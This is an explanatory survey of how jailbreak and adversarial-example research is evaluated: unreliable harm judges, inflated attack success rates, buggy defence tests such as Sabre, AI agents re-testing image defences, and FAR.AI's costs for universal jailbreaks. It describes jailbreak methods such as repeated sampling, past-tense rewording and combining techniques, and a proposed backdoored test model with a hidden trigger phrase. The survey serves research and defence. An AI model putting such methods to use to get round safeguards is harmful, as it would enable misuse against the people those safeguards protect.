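| Who or what decided | One output per request | 100 outputs per request |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Language model with scoring criteria | 0% | 50% |
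| Informal check by a person | | about 42% |

Much of the increase was real, since even the human reviewer found harmful outputs for about 42% of the requests. The phrase search also counted as successes some incoherent outputs that merely contained words from the request. The reviewer had no written criteria, so the 42% is only a rough guide.

An attack paper can therefore report a much higher success rate just by sampling more outputs. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which a new method scored 89% and GCG scored 31%, but the new method had 392 outputs per request and GCG had one. In their own test, they sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 up to 50 times each at a very high randomness setting, and the judge flagged at least one output for 83% of the requests. Most of the jailbreak methods in an earlier study of the same model had scored below 60%. However,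 complying with some of these supposedly harmful requests would have been harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

### What the audit could not measure

People labelled only outputs that StrongREJECT had already marked as harmful. The team skipped the others because most were refusals, and labelling them would have used up the budget without revealing many mistakes. As a result, nobody knows how many harmful outputs StrongREJECT missed, so the corrected success rates could be too low. Low success rates can also be wrong, because judges can miss harmful outputs. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) found that small changes to an output's style or wording, which left it just as harmful, could raise the share of harmful outputs a judge missed by as much as 24 percentage points.

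The selection also limits what the audit can show about how attacks work. Schwinn and colleagues found that outputs didn't become more harmful as an attack's search went on. But their sample contains few plain refusals, and a jailbreak's main purpose is to turn refusals into answers. Their own explanation is that the attacks get past the refusal but don't make the resulting text more harmful.

The paper is also inconsistent about how many labelled outputs were harmful. It lists 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 out of 6,642 is 22%. The distribution of labels indicates that the counts are right and the percentages are swapped. The paper says the number of outputs falls as the score rises from 1 to 5, so the top three scores can hold at most 60% of the outputs, and 78% can't be the harmful share.

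If 22% is correct, StrongREJECT was right about only one in five of the outputs that people checked, and a reported success rate of 80% would fall to about 17% after correction. If 78% is correct, the same rate would fall to about 63%, which is fairly mild inflation. Neither figure fits the paper's description of the two groups as relatively balanced. The 22% also pools attacks and models in unequal numbers, so it shouldn't be used to correct the score of any one attack.

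The audit tested no defended models either. Circuit Breakers, one of the defences in the twelve-defence study, trains a model to produce garbled text when it receives a harmful request. Schwinn and colleagues expect that such text could make judging still harder.

### Easier requests and harder tests

A simple remedy is to collect several flagged outputs for each request before counting a success. If the judge's precision is 40%, a single flagged output has a 40% chance of being harmful. The chance that at least one of five is harmful is 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%, again assuming that the judge's mistakes are independent.

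Using several judges is of limited help because they can make the same mistakes. On some requests, the four judges in the audit agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. The team used such cases to build JudgeStressTest, a set of 971 outputs for which at most one of the four judges matched the human label. To test whether such outputs are also hard for other judges, the team selected outputs using three judges and tested the fourth. One judge was right only 17% of the time on outputs that the other three had all got wrong. Developers can use the set to check whether a new judge makes the same mistakes.

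ReliableBench takes the opposite approach and keeps only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge. The judges' accuracy on these is 70%, which is still low for a measuring instrument. Even that figure is probably too high, because the team chose the requests by how well the judges matched the same labels, and some requests will have looked easy by luck. Dropping the hard requests also changes what the benchmark measures. If subtle harms are the hardest to judge, a model could do well on ReliableBench and still produce them. Schwinn and others have also proposed giving attacks goals that a program can check, so that researchers don't need a judge.

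### Judges that agree with people

Other researchers have found that their judges agree with people much more often. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), two people labelled 200 outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts, and GPT-4o-mini matched them on 93%. Of the 100 outputs it had flagged, only one was harmless. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) reports 94% and 98% agreement for two judges of attacks on AI agents. Both judges erred only by counting failed attacks as successful, but their precision still works out at 88% and 96%.

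The choice of outputs explains some of the gap. Suppose an attack test produces 900 plain refusals and 100 doubtful outputs. A judge that recognises every refusal and guesses on the rest would be right about 95% of the time overall, but only about half the time on the doubtful outputs, and the audit looked almost entirely at doubtful outputs. The HarmBench judge classified about 90% of the outputs in Gao's test correctly, while *JailbreakBench* (2024) found 78.3% agreement for the same judge on a set that included harmless requests worded to look harmful.

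The choice of judge probably matters too. All four judges in the audit are open models from 2024 or earlier, built or adapted for safety work, and none is a large general-purpose model. For *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), researchers deliberately picked hard cases and still agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 91% of 80 outputs. But the three small general-purpose models that Gao tested missed between 35% and 94% of the harmful outputs.

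A judge's mistakes don't always change a paper's conclusions. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a person agreed with the judge on only 80% of 250 outputs, many of them borderline by design. Replacing the judge's verdicts with the person's would have shifted the success rates by at most 7 percentage points and left the main rankings unchanged.

But even a judge that agrees well with people can greatly inflate the success rate against a robust model. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tested GPT-4 as a judge and found 92% agreement with the majority of three experts. It flagged 4.8% of harmless outputs and missed 13.2% of harmful ones. If those error rates stayed the same, 1,000 outputs from models of differing robustness would give these results:

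| Truly harmful | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Reported success rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (50%) | 434 | 24 | 45.8% | 95% |
| 100 (10%) | 87 | 43 | 13.0% | 67% |
| 20 (2%) | 17 | 47 | 6.4% | 27% |

The attack success rate measured by the judge is slightly below the true rate for the weakest model and more than three times the true rate for the most robust one. As developers make models safer, judge errors will account for a larger share of reported successes unless judges also improve.

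In practice, a judge's error rates vary between models. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that people agreed with Llama Guard, a widely used judge, on 93% of outputs from one model and 77% of those from another. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a precision figure from another paper, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring and reporting a judge's errors separately for each model and each attack.

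## Who re-tests published defences, and what rewards them

An attack paper looks better when the attack success rate is high, and a defence paper looks better when it is low. In both cases, the people who choose the test benefit from the result. The re-tests showed that many scores were wrong, but not why the designers had stopped attacking their own defences when they did, so we can't tell from the re-tests whether this incentive produced the bad scores.

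### What each side gains from a test

Carlini's essay *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020), which accompanied the re-test of thirteen defences, sets out the case for blaming incentives. It describes a researcher who has spent six months building a defence and now has to test it. If a serious attempt to break the defence fails, the researcher has done more work for the same score, and if it succeeds, the researcher has nothing to publish, because conferences seldom accept negative results.

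Reviewers could demand stronger tests, but few know how to judge one. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS were each receiving 50 to 100 papers on defences at the time, and Carlini expected a few bad ones to get through because no expert happened to review them. He also thought reviewers were pushing designers to claim too much, because they never accepted good papers that promised protection only under a narrow threat model. In his view, nearly every paper that promised strong protection under all threat models was wrong.

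Researchers have little to gain from re-testing a single defence that someone else published. Carlini and colleagues, whose 2025 benchmark AutoAdvExBench is described below, write that academics typically don't count breaking one defence as a "research contribution". Published re-tests therefore tend to cover eight to thirteen defences at once and look for a failure that several share. One re-test of thirteen defences took four researchers two months.

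This work also depends on very few people. The AutoAdvExBench paper counts over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective, and Carlini wrote or co-wrote four of the five works it cites for that figure. (He also co-wrote the paper, so the choice of citations may exaggerate his share.)

Some evidence points the other way. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that attacks are easier to publish than defences, because an attack has to work only once while reviewers expect a defence to hold up everywhere. Zhang sorted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. Computer vision conferences leaned most heavily towards attacks, followed by security conferences:

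| Where the papers appeared | Attack papers for each defence paper |
|---|---|
| ECCV (computer vision) | 17.00 |
| ICCV (computer vision) | 10.00 |
| CVPR (computer vision) | 4.64 |
| USENIX Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | 3.00 |
| ICLR | 0.95 |
| ICML | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | 0.82 |

The last three are the conferences that accepted the defences re-tested in 2018 and 2020, and defence papers slightly outnumber attack papers there. The counts also depend heavily on which reviews Zhang included. One review, on black-box attacks, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, while another, on certified robustness, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers.

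Zhang's figures conflict with Carlini's account less than they seem to, because most attack papers present a new attack or a new target rather than check whether someone else's defence does what its paper claims. If reviewers do hold defences to a higher standard, that could even make overestimates more common. Reviewers who expect a high score but can't check how the designers got it will tend to accept papers with weak tests.

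### How a ranking picks out the errors

Scores can mislead readers even if every designer is honest. Suppose ten teams each propose a defence with a true robust accuracy of 45%. Their attacks vary in strength, so each team overestimates its defence by 0 to 30 points, with every amount in that range equally likely. The average reported score is 60%.

The ten errors divide the range from 0 to 30 into eleven gaps, which are equally large on average. The largest error should therefore lie about ten elevenths of the way up:

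expected largest overestimate = 30 × 10/11 ≈ 27 points

expected top score ≈ 45% + 27 points = 72%

Ranking the ten defences by score will put the one with the weakest test first. It will seem about 12 points more robust than the average, although all ten are equally robust.

If an eleventh team has a better defence, with a true robust accuracy of 55%, and its attack finds every weakness, it will report 55%. It will come first only if all ten rivals overestimate by less than 10 points, which has a probability of (1/3)¹⁰, or about one in 59,000. On average, six or seven rivals will rank above it. A conference that accepted only defences with a reported score of at least 65% would reject the best defence and accept about three of the others, whose scores would be 25 points too high on average.

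These numbers are invented, and the effect depends on how much the tests differ. If every team used the same weak attack and overestimated its score by 15 points, the ranking would still be right.

In practice the tests differed a lot. When Croce and Hein re-tested published networks with AutoAttack, four of the five highest reported scores on CIFAR-10 fell by more than 20 points. Of the other 44 networks without random components, only nine lost more than 10 points. Errors were concentrated among the highest reported scores, as the sum predicts. This would happen whatever caused the errors, so it is not evidence of the designers' motives.

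### A precise target that nobody could compute

A ranking requires a score that everyone accepts. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) explains how the field came to have one. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier helped to introduce robustness to small pixel changes as a toy problem. He and his earlier co-authors expected it to be easy to evaluate and hoped a solution would carry over to harder problems. A fixed limit on pixel changes and a single score made follow-up papers easy to write. By July 2018, well over fifty papers were using much the same rules.

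Defences were hard to evaluate because nobody had an efficient way to compute the score exactly, so designers reported how their defences scored against their own attacks. Gilmer and colleagues describe the result as "cycles of falsification", in which one paper claims robustness and a later one refutes it. By the time they wrote, three re-tests had overturned the claims of 18 defences.

Unclear rules added to the trouble, especially for detectors of adversarial examples. Many papers on detection didn't specify whether the attacker or the defender acts first. A detector could succeed when the attacker has to act first, because the defender can learn to recognise a fixed collection of altered pictures, but fail when the attacker can study the detector and make pictures that it will miss. Gilmer and colleagues think clearer rules might have avoided the cycle in which Carlini and Wagner broke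 many of the detectors.

Solutions to the toy problem also worked poorly outside it. Gilmer's team took Mądry's network for handwritten digits, then the best under the standard rules, and changed only the background of each picture, with no limit on the size of the change. The digits remained readable, but accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also fooled the network, typically after about six tries, and required no knowledge of it.

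They also looked for a real situation in which an attacker would have to make changes too small for anyone to notice, and didn't find one. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Researchers seem to have focused on these tiny changes mainly because they made a precise and convenient target.

Incentives alone can't explain the series of refuted defences. People who build ordinary image classifiers want high scores just as much, yet their field has had no comparable series of refutations. Ordinary accuracy on a fixed test set is exact, so anyone with the network and the pictures can check it in a few minutes. But a robustness score depends on how hard someone has tried to lower it, so a designer who wants a high score can get one by not trying very hard, perhaps without noticing.

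### What designers have said

There is little direct evidence about why designers test their own defences badly. Carlini believes they do so because their time is limited, not because they set out to. In his view, a strong attack takes a lot of time, nobody requires one, and the best possible outcome is a negative result. Carlini and colleagues add in their 2019 guidelines that researchers who have worked hard on a defence can easily assume that it works, particularly if the first attacks fail. Both explanations are believable, but they are mostly the impressions of people who test other researchers' defences.

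*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) surveyed researchers about common pitfalls in their own papers, and 49 of them replied, a response rate of 36%. All of them agreed that their paper might suffer from at least one pitfall, and most thought that their community wasn't sufficiently aware of the problem. This is some evidence that ignorance is the cause. However, the survey covered machine learning in computer security generally, not defences against adversarial examples, and the researchers who didn't reply may have seen things differently. People explaining their own mistakes are also more likely to mention a lack of awareness than a wish to get published.

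Sabre, a defence by Diallo and Patras, filters a picture before an adversarially trained network classifies it. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, accepted their paper on it. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) traced Sabre's high scores to one line of the evaluation code, which replaced a useful slope with a much worse approximation. With that line corrected, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%.

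Diallo and Patras then changed the code three times, and Carlini broke each new version with another one-line change. In the last version, PGD made the defence more accurate. Carlini added a minus sign to reverse the attack's steps, and accuracy fell to 4%.

Diallo and Patras replied to an early draft, and Carlini printed their reply in full. They had understood an "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the most suitable existing attack for each input. They had considered designing an attack specifically against Sabre to be outside the paper's scope and left it for future work. Their paper also reported about 93% accuracy at a limit of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every picture plain grey. They accepted the objection to this figure in theory, but said no particular attack was guaranteed to find such a change.

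This suggests a misunderstanding more than an attempt to deceive. Diallo and Patras treated robustness as the ability to survive a list of known attacks. Six years earlier, Gilmer's team had described the same confusion about whether the attacker or the defender moves first. However, Diallo and Patras were defending a published paper, so they had a reason to present their choices favourably.

The Sabre paper contains another error that is harder to blame on a weak attack. It reported a robust accuracy of about 30% for ordinary adversarial training on handwritten digits, when the correct figure is around 90%. Testing with a weak attack would have made the figure too high. Diallo and Patras explained that they had trained this rival method with a 7-step attack instead of the usual 40-step one. Whatever the reason, the low figure made Sabre look like a much larger advance, so they had little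 reason to question it.

### Whether difficulty explains it better

The main rival explanation is that testing a defence well is hard. Zimmermann and colleagues compare it to proving a theorem, where it is difficult to write a correct proof but easy to write a wrong one. On this view, motives matter little, because even researchers who cared only about the truth would often publish scores that were too high. The re-test by Tramèr and colleagues partly supports this, since most of the designers had tried adaptive attacks and still missed the weaknesses.

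Seven months after that re-test, Carlini tried to show how easy the work can be. In *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples* (2020), he filmed himself attacking a defence that CCS, another leading security conference, was about to publish. The defence plants "trapdoors" in a network to attract attacks, so that a detector can recognise the altered pictures they produce. The usual measure of such a detector is the chance that it gives a random altered picture a higher suspicion score than a random ordinary one. Guessing would give 0.5.

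| Time since opening the code | What Carlini had done | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|
| 44 minutes | Reproduced the result in the designers' paper | as published |
| 1 hour 12 minutes | Adjusted the loss function | 0.40 |
| 1 hour 56 minutes | Split the loss into two modes | 0.25 |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | Tuned the settings and run the attack for longer | 0.017 |

Carlini concludes that people greatly overestimate how hard it is to break a published defence, and that the work is often "purely mechanical". In February he had named the difficulty of proper evaluation as the first of three causes of the problem. Both can be true if the work is hard to learn but routine once learned. His two and a half hours suggest that designers could have tested their defences much better by asking an experienced colleague to spend an afternoon on it. They don't show how long the designers themselves would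 have needed, because Carlini had been breaking defences for years.

Reviewers can't always be excused for missing a flawed evaluation, although Zimmermann and colleagues also argue that readers have few chances to spot one without studying the code. Sabre's accuracy on spoken commands rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under PGD. When Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and a screenshot from the paper and asked for one cause for concern, it identified this increase. From another screenshot, it identified the impossible result at a limit of 0.5. Carlini suspects that reviewers are more tempted by a claim of near-perfect robustness than by a small improvement.

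What happened after AutoAttack came out is perhaps the best evidence for difficulty. Designers could now run a strong test without any special skill, and many of their scores then matched Croce and Hein's. Those designers presumably wanted to publish as much as their predecessors had. If the desire for a high score had been the whole problem, an easier test wouldn't have helped much. (Reviewers also began to expect AutoAttack results, though, so the incentives changed at about the same time.)

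Difficulty and incentives together explain more than either does alone. Difficulty accounts for the errors, while incentives help to explain why designers didn't look harder for them and why the papers with the largest errors drew the most attention. How much each contributed is unknown. The case for incentives rests on a plausible mechanism, the opinions of a few experienced testers and individual disputes such as the one over Sabre, none of which shows how large the effect was.

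### Re-testing for a few dollars

If re-tests are rare because they take an expert's time and bring little credit, cheap automated ones could help even if incentives stay the same. AutoAdvExBench measures how close AI agents are to doing this work. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and must alter the pictures within a permitted limit so that the defence misclassifies them. A program then runs the defence on the altered pictures and counts the mistakes, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's judgement.

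To build the benchmark, Carlini and colleagues searched ten years of papers on a large preprint server:

| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Papers collected | 612,495 |
| Possibly about adversarial machine learning | just over 10,000 |
| Possibly proposing a defence | 1,652 |
| Certainly a defence, with public code, and different enough from the others | 211 |
| Code that the team could run | 46 |

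The 46 defences out of 1,652, or 3%, are not a measure of how many are reproducible. The team had used a language model to pick out the 1,652 and told it to include doubtful cases, so some weren't defences at all. Others had no public code. The team also dropped many that were too similar to one another, such as the dozens of variants of adversarial training that an evaluator would attack in the same way.

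At the last step, 165 of the 211 defences with public code wouldn't run after a few hours of work on each. Most failed because of outdated software libraries or missing instructions for installing the code or training the model. Carlini's team stress that this doesn't make the papers wrong. But an outsider who wanted to check one of those 165 scores would have to repair the code, or rewrite it from the paper, before starting on an attack.

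Some of the 46 papers had more than one defence or implementation, so the team had 51 real defences to attack. The team added 24 exercises from a course Google had published on testing robustness. These exercises use ideas from published defences, but in code rewritten to be short and clear.

The final version of the paper, from July 2025, reports how many defences the agents broke. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from an earlier version, released that March.

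| Attacker | Real research code | Exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the real defences. Messy code seems to account for much of the difference. In the March version, the agent worked in four steps: run the defence in a standard form, make its gradients usable, try a one-step attack, then try PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 of the 51 real defences, including 20 where it didn't get past the first step. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version.

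When an agent got as far as PGD and the attack failed, the cause was usually obfuscated gradients, which the agents never managed to fix even though the standard remedies had been public since 2018. Giving an agent the published attack on a defence didn't noticeably help either.

The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in model usage. A designer, reviewer or conference could afford to make them for every submission, even if the results didn't lead to a paper.

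However, these figures use a rule suggested by Carlini and colleagues, which counts a defence as broken if its accuracy under attack is less than half its accuracy on unaltered pictures. By this rule, Mądry's CIFAR-10 network narrowly survives AutoAttack, with 44.04% accuracy against a threshold of 43.57%. The rule ignores what accuracy was claimed, so a network that honestly claimed 40% could count as broken, while one that claimed 70% and really had 45% could count as unbroken. The benchmark therefore measures the agents' skill and doesn't count false claims. An agent's failure to break a defence also doesn't prove that the defence is robust, any more than a failed run of PGD does.

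The scores are well over a year old and probably understate what agents can do. In March 2026, the project's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, still listed no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Claudini* reported in 2026 that agents had also improved the attack algorithms that researchers use against language models.

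## Proposals to make robustness research measurable, and the objections

An AI agent can re-test an image defence for a few dollars because a program only has to count wrong labels. Testing whether a language model stays harmless is much harder, since people disagree about what counts as harmful and automated judges often get it wrong. In their February 2025 position paper, Schwinn and colleagues therefore propose that researchers study some problems simple enough that scores can be compared across papers, even if those problems are further from the dangers people worry about.

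### Why scores for language models are hard to compare

Alignment here means training a model to behave as its developer intends, and robustness means maintaining that behaviour under attack. A test that sends a model harmful requests measures both at once. Schwinn and colleagues give copyright as an example. Some benchmarks count reproducing protected text as a failure, but some developers never trained their models to withhold it, so those models may reproduce it without any attack.

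Suppose that a quarter of a benchmark's requests ask for copyrighted text, and that attacks succeed on 10% of the other requests for both model A and model B. Model A's developer trained it to withhold copyrighted text, and attacks succeed on 10% of those requests too. Model B gives out the text whenever anyone asks. The overall attack success rates are

model A: 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 10% = 10%

model B: 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 100% = 32.5%

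The attacks made no difference to B's behaviour on copyrighted text, and B is as robust as A on everything else, yet B looks three times as easy to attack as A.

Scores also depend on many choices in how the tests are run. Researchers collect requests, run an attack that optimises a proxy for harm, and pass the outputs to a judge. Two teams with the same model, requests and attack can get different scores because their software splits text into tokens differently, stores the model's parameters at different precision or adds different hidden formatting to each request. If the judge is a commercial model, its developer may change it between papers.

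Evaluators of language models can't rely on one of the checks that exposed bad tests of image defences, which was to see whether an attack with no limit on changes to the image always succeeded. Attacks on language models usually have no limit on wording, yet automated ones often fail even against models with no added defence. When one fails, the evaluator can't tell whether the model is robust or the attack is weak.

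Many researchers compete to break the newest commercial models, which outsiders can't inspect. In 2023, researchers found that attacks built on open models also worked on the largest commercial ones. Some of the commercial models resisted these attacks soon afterwards, but Schwinn and colleagues point out that it is still unclear whether the models became more robust or the companies found a way to block that particular kind of attack.

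### Goals that a program can check

Schwinn and colleagues suggest splitting the problem into separate benchmarks, each covering one narrow kind of harmful output. In a benchmark for slurs, for example, an attack would succeed if it got the model to use one. A program can check for slurs far more reliably than a judge can assess instructions for a weapon, and people are less likely to disagree about the result. The benchmark would still need a few rules, such as how to score a refusal that quotes a slur. Researchers could release benchmarks for other kinds of harm one at a time.

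People who develop attacks could compare them without producing any harmful outputs. Many attacks already work by raising the probability that the model's answer begins with words of agreement. On an open model, researchers can measure this probability at every step and compare how far two methods raise it with the same amount of computing. This shows how well a method searches, but not how dangerous it is, because a model can agree to help and then write something useless.

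Schwinn and colleagues also propose a test in which developers train a model to reveal a secret key only if the input contains a hidden phrase. Attackers who don't know the phrase would then try to extract the key. A program can check whether the key appears in the output, and everyone knows beforehand that at least one input works, so a failed attack must have missed it. Zimmermann's team used the same idea when they planted adversarial examples in image classifiers. Academics don't know how companies protect their products, so Schwinn and colleagues suggest that companies could supply the test models.

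Knowing that a working phrase exists isn't quite enough to test an attack, though. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ phrases of ten tokens. If the model responds to every wrong phrase in exactly the same way, no attack can do better than guessing, and an attack's failure is not evidence about its quality. The model has to behave slightly differently as an attacker gets closer to the right phrase. Its developers would therefore need to show both that the phrase works and that some practical attack can find it.

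### Open models, fixed versions and shared tests

Schwinn and colleagues want academics to work mainly on open models, whose parameters anyone can download, because a second team can then repeat a test on exactly the same model. They think it is worth studying even fairly small models, with about 7 billion parameters, because nobody has made those robust either. For work on commercial systems, they propose that companies give researchers access to fixed versions that stay available for a guaranteed period.

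Some researchers want community leaderboards modelled on RobustBench, with the same attacks, defences and scoring for everyone. They also want reviewers to discourage attacks without public code, and designers to test each new defence against a broad, well-documented set of attacks instead of only the latest one. These changes would make scores easier to compare, but a broad set of attacks is still a static test that does not adapt to the defence.

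In their position paper, Schwinn and colleagues accepted that adaptive attacks remain crucial, but predicted that outsiders would seldom re-test defences for language models as they did for image classifiers, because the models are expensive to run and attacks on them are inefficient. They promised to revisit their arguments a year or more after publication and invited critics to join them. Their prediction about re-tests was only partly right. Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve defences eight months later, but needed far more people than the re-tests of image defences had. Automated attackers made such tests cheaper in 2026.

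### A bleaker view of the same problem

Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr reach a similar diagnosis in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (ICML 2026). Their first version came out at about the same time as Schwinn's paper and had a milder title about problems getting harder to solve and to evaluate.

"Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate" argues that researchers struggled for a decade even with a well-defined toy problem, making models robust to small pixel changes, and have now moved on to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. It examines six areas of research, including jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to make a model forget something it has learned.

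For simple classifiers, researchers could define forgetting exactly. A model has forgotten a training example if nobody can distinguish it from a model that never saw that example, and some methods achieve this. Developers of language models now want to remove a whole subject, such as dangerous knowledge about bioweapons, while keeping the rest of biology. The relevant facts are scattered across the training data, and training a second model without them for comparison costs too much.

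Attackers may also have more power than before. Some researchers try to build open models that stay harmless even if someone trains them further. This threat model would be pointless for an image classifier, because the attacker could train the classifier to give wrong answers. Someone attacking a language model doesn't mind damaging its other abilities as long as it outputs the harmful information. The evaluator then has to search over changes to the model's parameters as well as its input, and there are often a thousand times as many parameters as input values.

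An attack can succeed without revealing a new weakness, as when a user asks a model to repeat harmful text that the user has supplied. A defence can also get a higher score than it deserves if its output filter works much like the judge, because the filter blocks everything the judge would have flagged and both miss the same harmful outputs.

Both papers recommend narrow, formal problems for scientific work, but they differ over attacks on commercial models. Schwinn and colleagues think academics should put reliable findings ahead of breaking the latest product. Rando and colleagues see value in an attack on a vaguely defined problem if the potential harm is clear and immediate. They ask researchers to state whether each paper aims to expose a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding, so that others can judge it by the right standard. This seems the better rule, because people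 need to know that a product gives out dangerous information even if nobody can repeat the attack next month, while a claim that one attack method is better than another is of little use unless someone else can check it.

Rando and colleagues are also less hopeful than Schwinn's team, who describe language models as a chance for a fresh start. Rando's team warn that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress. Their paper's title is stronger than their argument, however. They accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but think that the gains are mostly against typical attacks and that robustness against the worst ones has barely improved.

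### Objections to simpler problems

Research on simple problems may drift away from real threats, as Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge. For example, people discovered that putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to make most leading models comply. Automated attacks hadn't revealed this weakness, and a researcher working only on slurs or hidden keys would have had no reason to look for it. In image classification, work on small pixel changes gave little protection against other changes, but it did give researchers a score they could largely trust and improve.

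This objection is probably stronger for defences than for attacks. A method that is good at finding hidden phrases may well be good at finding other inputs too, but a defence that stops slurs may have learned only a list of words.

A second difficulty is that most people use closed models, which companies surround with filters and monitors that researchers can't download. Open models may be nearly as capable but much less well protected. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported in December that open models did worst on a new safety tracker. In *Security Stress Test*, the research nonprofit FAR.AI describes how an old, publicly known attack worked unchanged on the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Developers can't patch copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. This is a safety problem, but it lets a team repeat a test two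 years later on exactly the same model. Tests on open models can therefore show which methods work, but not how safe commercial products are.

Progress in AI may also make small studies obsolete. The recorded contest attacks quickly went out of date once newer Gemini models came out. AI agents have also begun to solve one of the sub-problems that Schwinn's team wanted academics to study, by inventing better search methods for attacks. But researchers can recognise a better method only by comparing it with older ones on the same task. Some small problems also stay relevant for years. After more than a decade of work, no known classifier resists small pixel changes as well as people do.

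Filters are the most promising reason to think that language model defences won't repeat the history of image defences. A second model can read a language model's answer and block it if it is harmful, whereas an image classifier outputs only a label, which gives a filter very little to examine. Schwinn and colleagues count such filtering as a new opportunity for defenders. Rando and colleagues agree that layers of filters have helped to protect users, but object that outsiders can't properly test complicated, secret systems.

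Opinion among people who test these systems has shifted somewhat. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* introduces Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, as having spent a decade on robustness and having been fairly pessimistic until recently about stopping misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported breaking every leading model tested, though it took far more effort than before.

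Some researchers consider jailbreaks an easier problem than adversarial examples, because a classifier must answer "guacamole" for guacamole but never for a cat, whereas a chatbot could refuse ever to explain how to make explosives. Rando and colleagues respond that an attacker can split a harmful request into several harmless-looking questions, so it is still difficult to define what the chatbot must never reveal and to test that it never does.

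### Shared benchmarks since 2024

Researchers had begun to standardise tests before either position paper appeared. HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from 2024, each gave different teams the same harmful requests to test models with. Five of RobustBench's eight designers also worked on JailbreakBench.

Developers didn't always use the benchmarks that were available. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) cite a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which developers had used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. Companies mostly reported results on a few benchmarks they chose themselves. Kaiyom's team therefore ran 24 well-known models on the same five benchmarks, including HarmBench.

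Schwinn and colleagues wrote in 2025 that such projects standardised only parts of an evaluation, such as the requests and attacks. Researchers still mostly copied attacks from earlier papers into their own software and adapted them there, which can introduce small, unnoticed differences. Shared requests also don't help much if the judge is unreliable, and the audit behind ReliableBench later found that HarmBench's judge was unreliable.

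### What it costs to break a commercial model

FAR.AI launched a leaderboard in July 2026 that ranks commercial models by what it costs to get past their safeguards. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which they define as reusable methods that get a model to help with at least three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

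They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. There are more than 100 million possible combinations. The team tested 1,000 random ones and another 500 that an experienced tester had put together by hand. They used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so a combination had to pass three rounds for each model and field:

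1. It works on at least 4 of 8 requests.
2. It works on at least 12 of 24 new requests.
3. It works on at least 54 of all 72 requests.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 made by the tester | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
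| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

About 6% of the random combinations worked on Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the tester's, even though the tester's weren't tailored to any particular model. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. The two searches mostly found the same weak points, so a low-effort random search seems to be a reasonable guide to where a poorly protected model is weakest.

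The costs for the two weaker models are simple averages: the money spent on testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. A real attacker may need only one, so Timm and colleagues also made a more detailed estimate:

cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried before one works × attempts per combination

The estimate assumes a careful attacker who tries each combination on 8 of 103 requests and sends the other 95 only if at least half of the first 8 succeed. If a tenth of the combinations pass the first test, the attacker sends an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 requests per combination, instead of 103. The estimate goes up if the successful jailbreaks are mostly variations on one idea, because the attacker then has fewer separate weaknesses to find.

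Both methods rank the models the same way, but they rank the fields differently. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, describes cyberattacks as the cheapest field for Grok 4.5, at $24. In the detailed estimate, a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks costs $206, more than in any other field where random search found one. The dollar figures are useful for roughly comparing models, but they shouldn't be read as the actual price of an attack.

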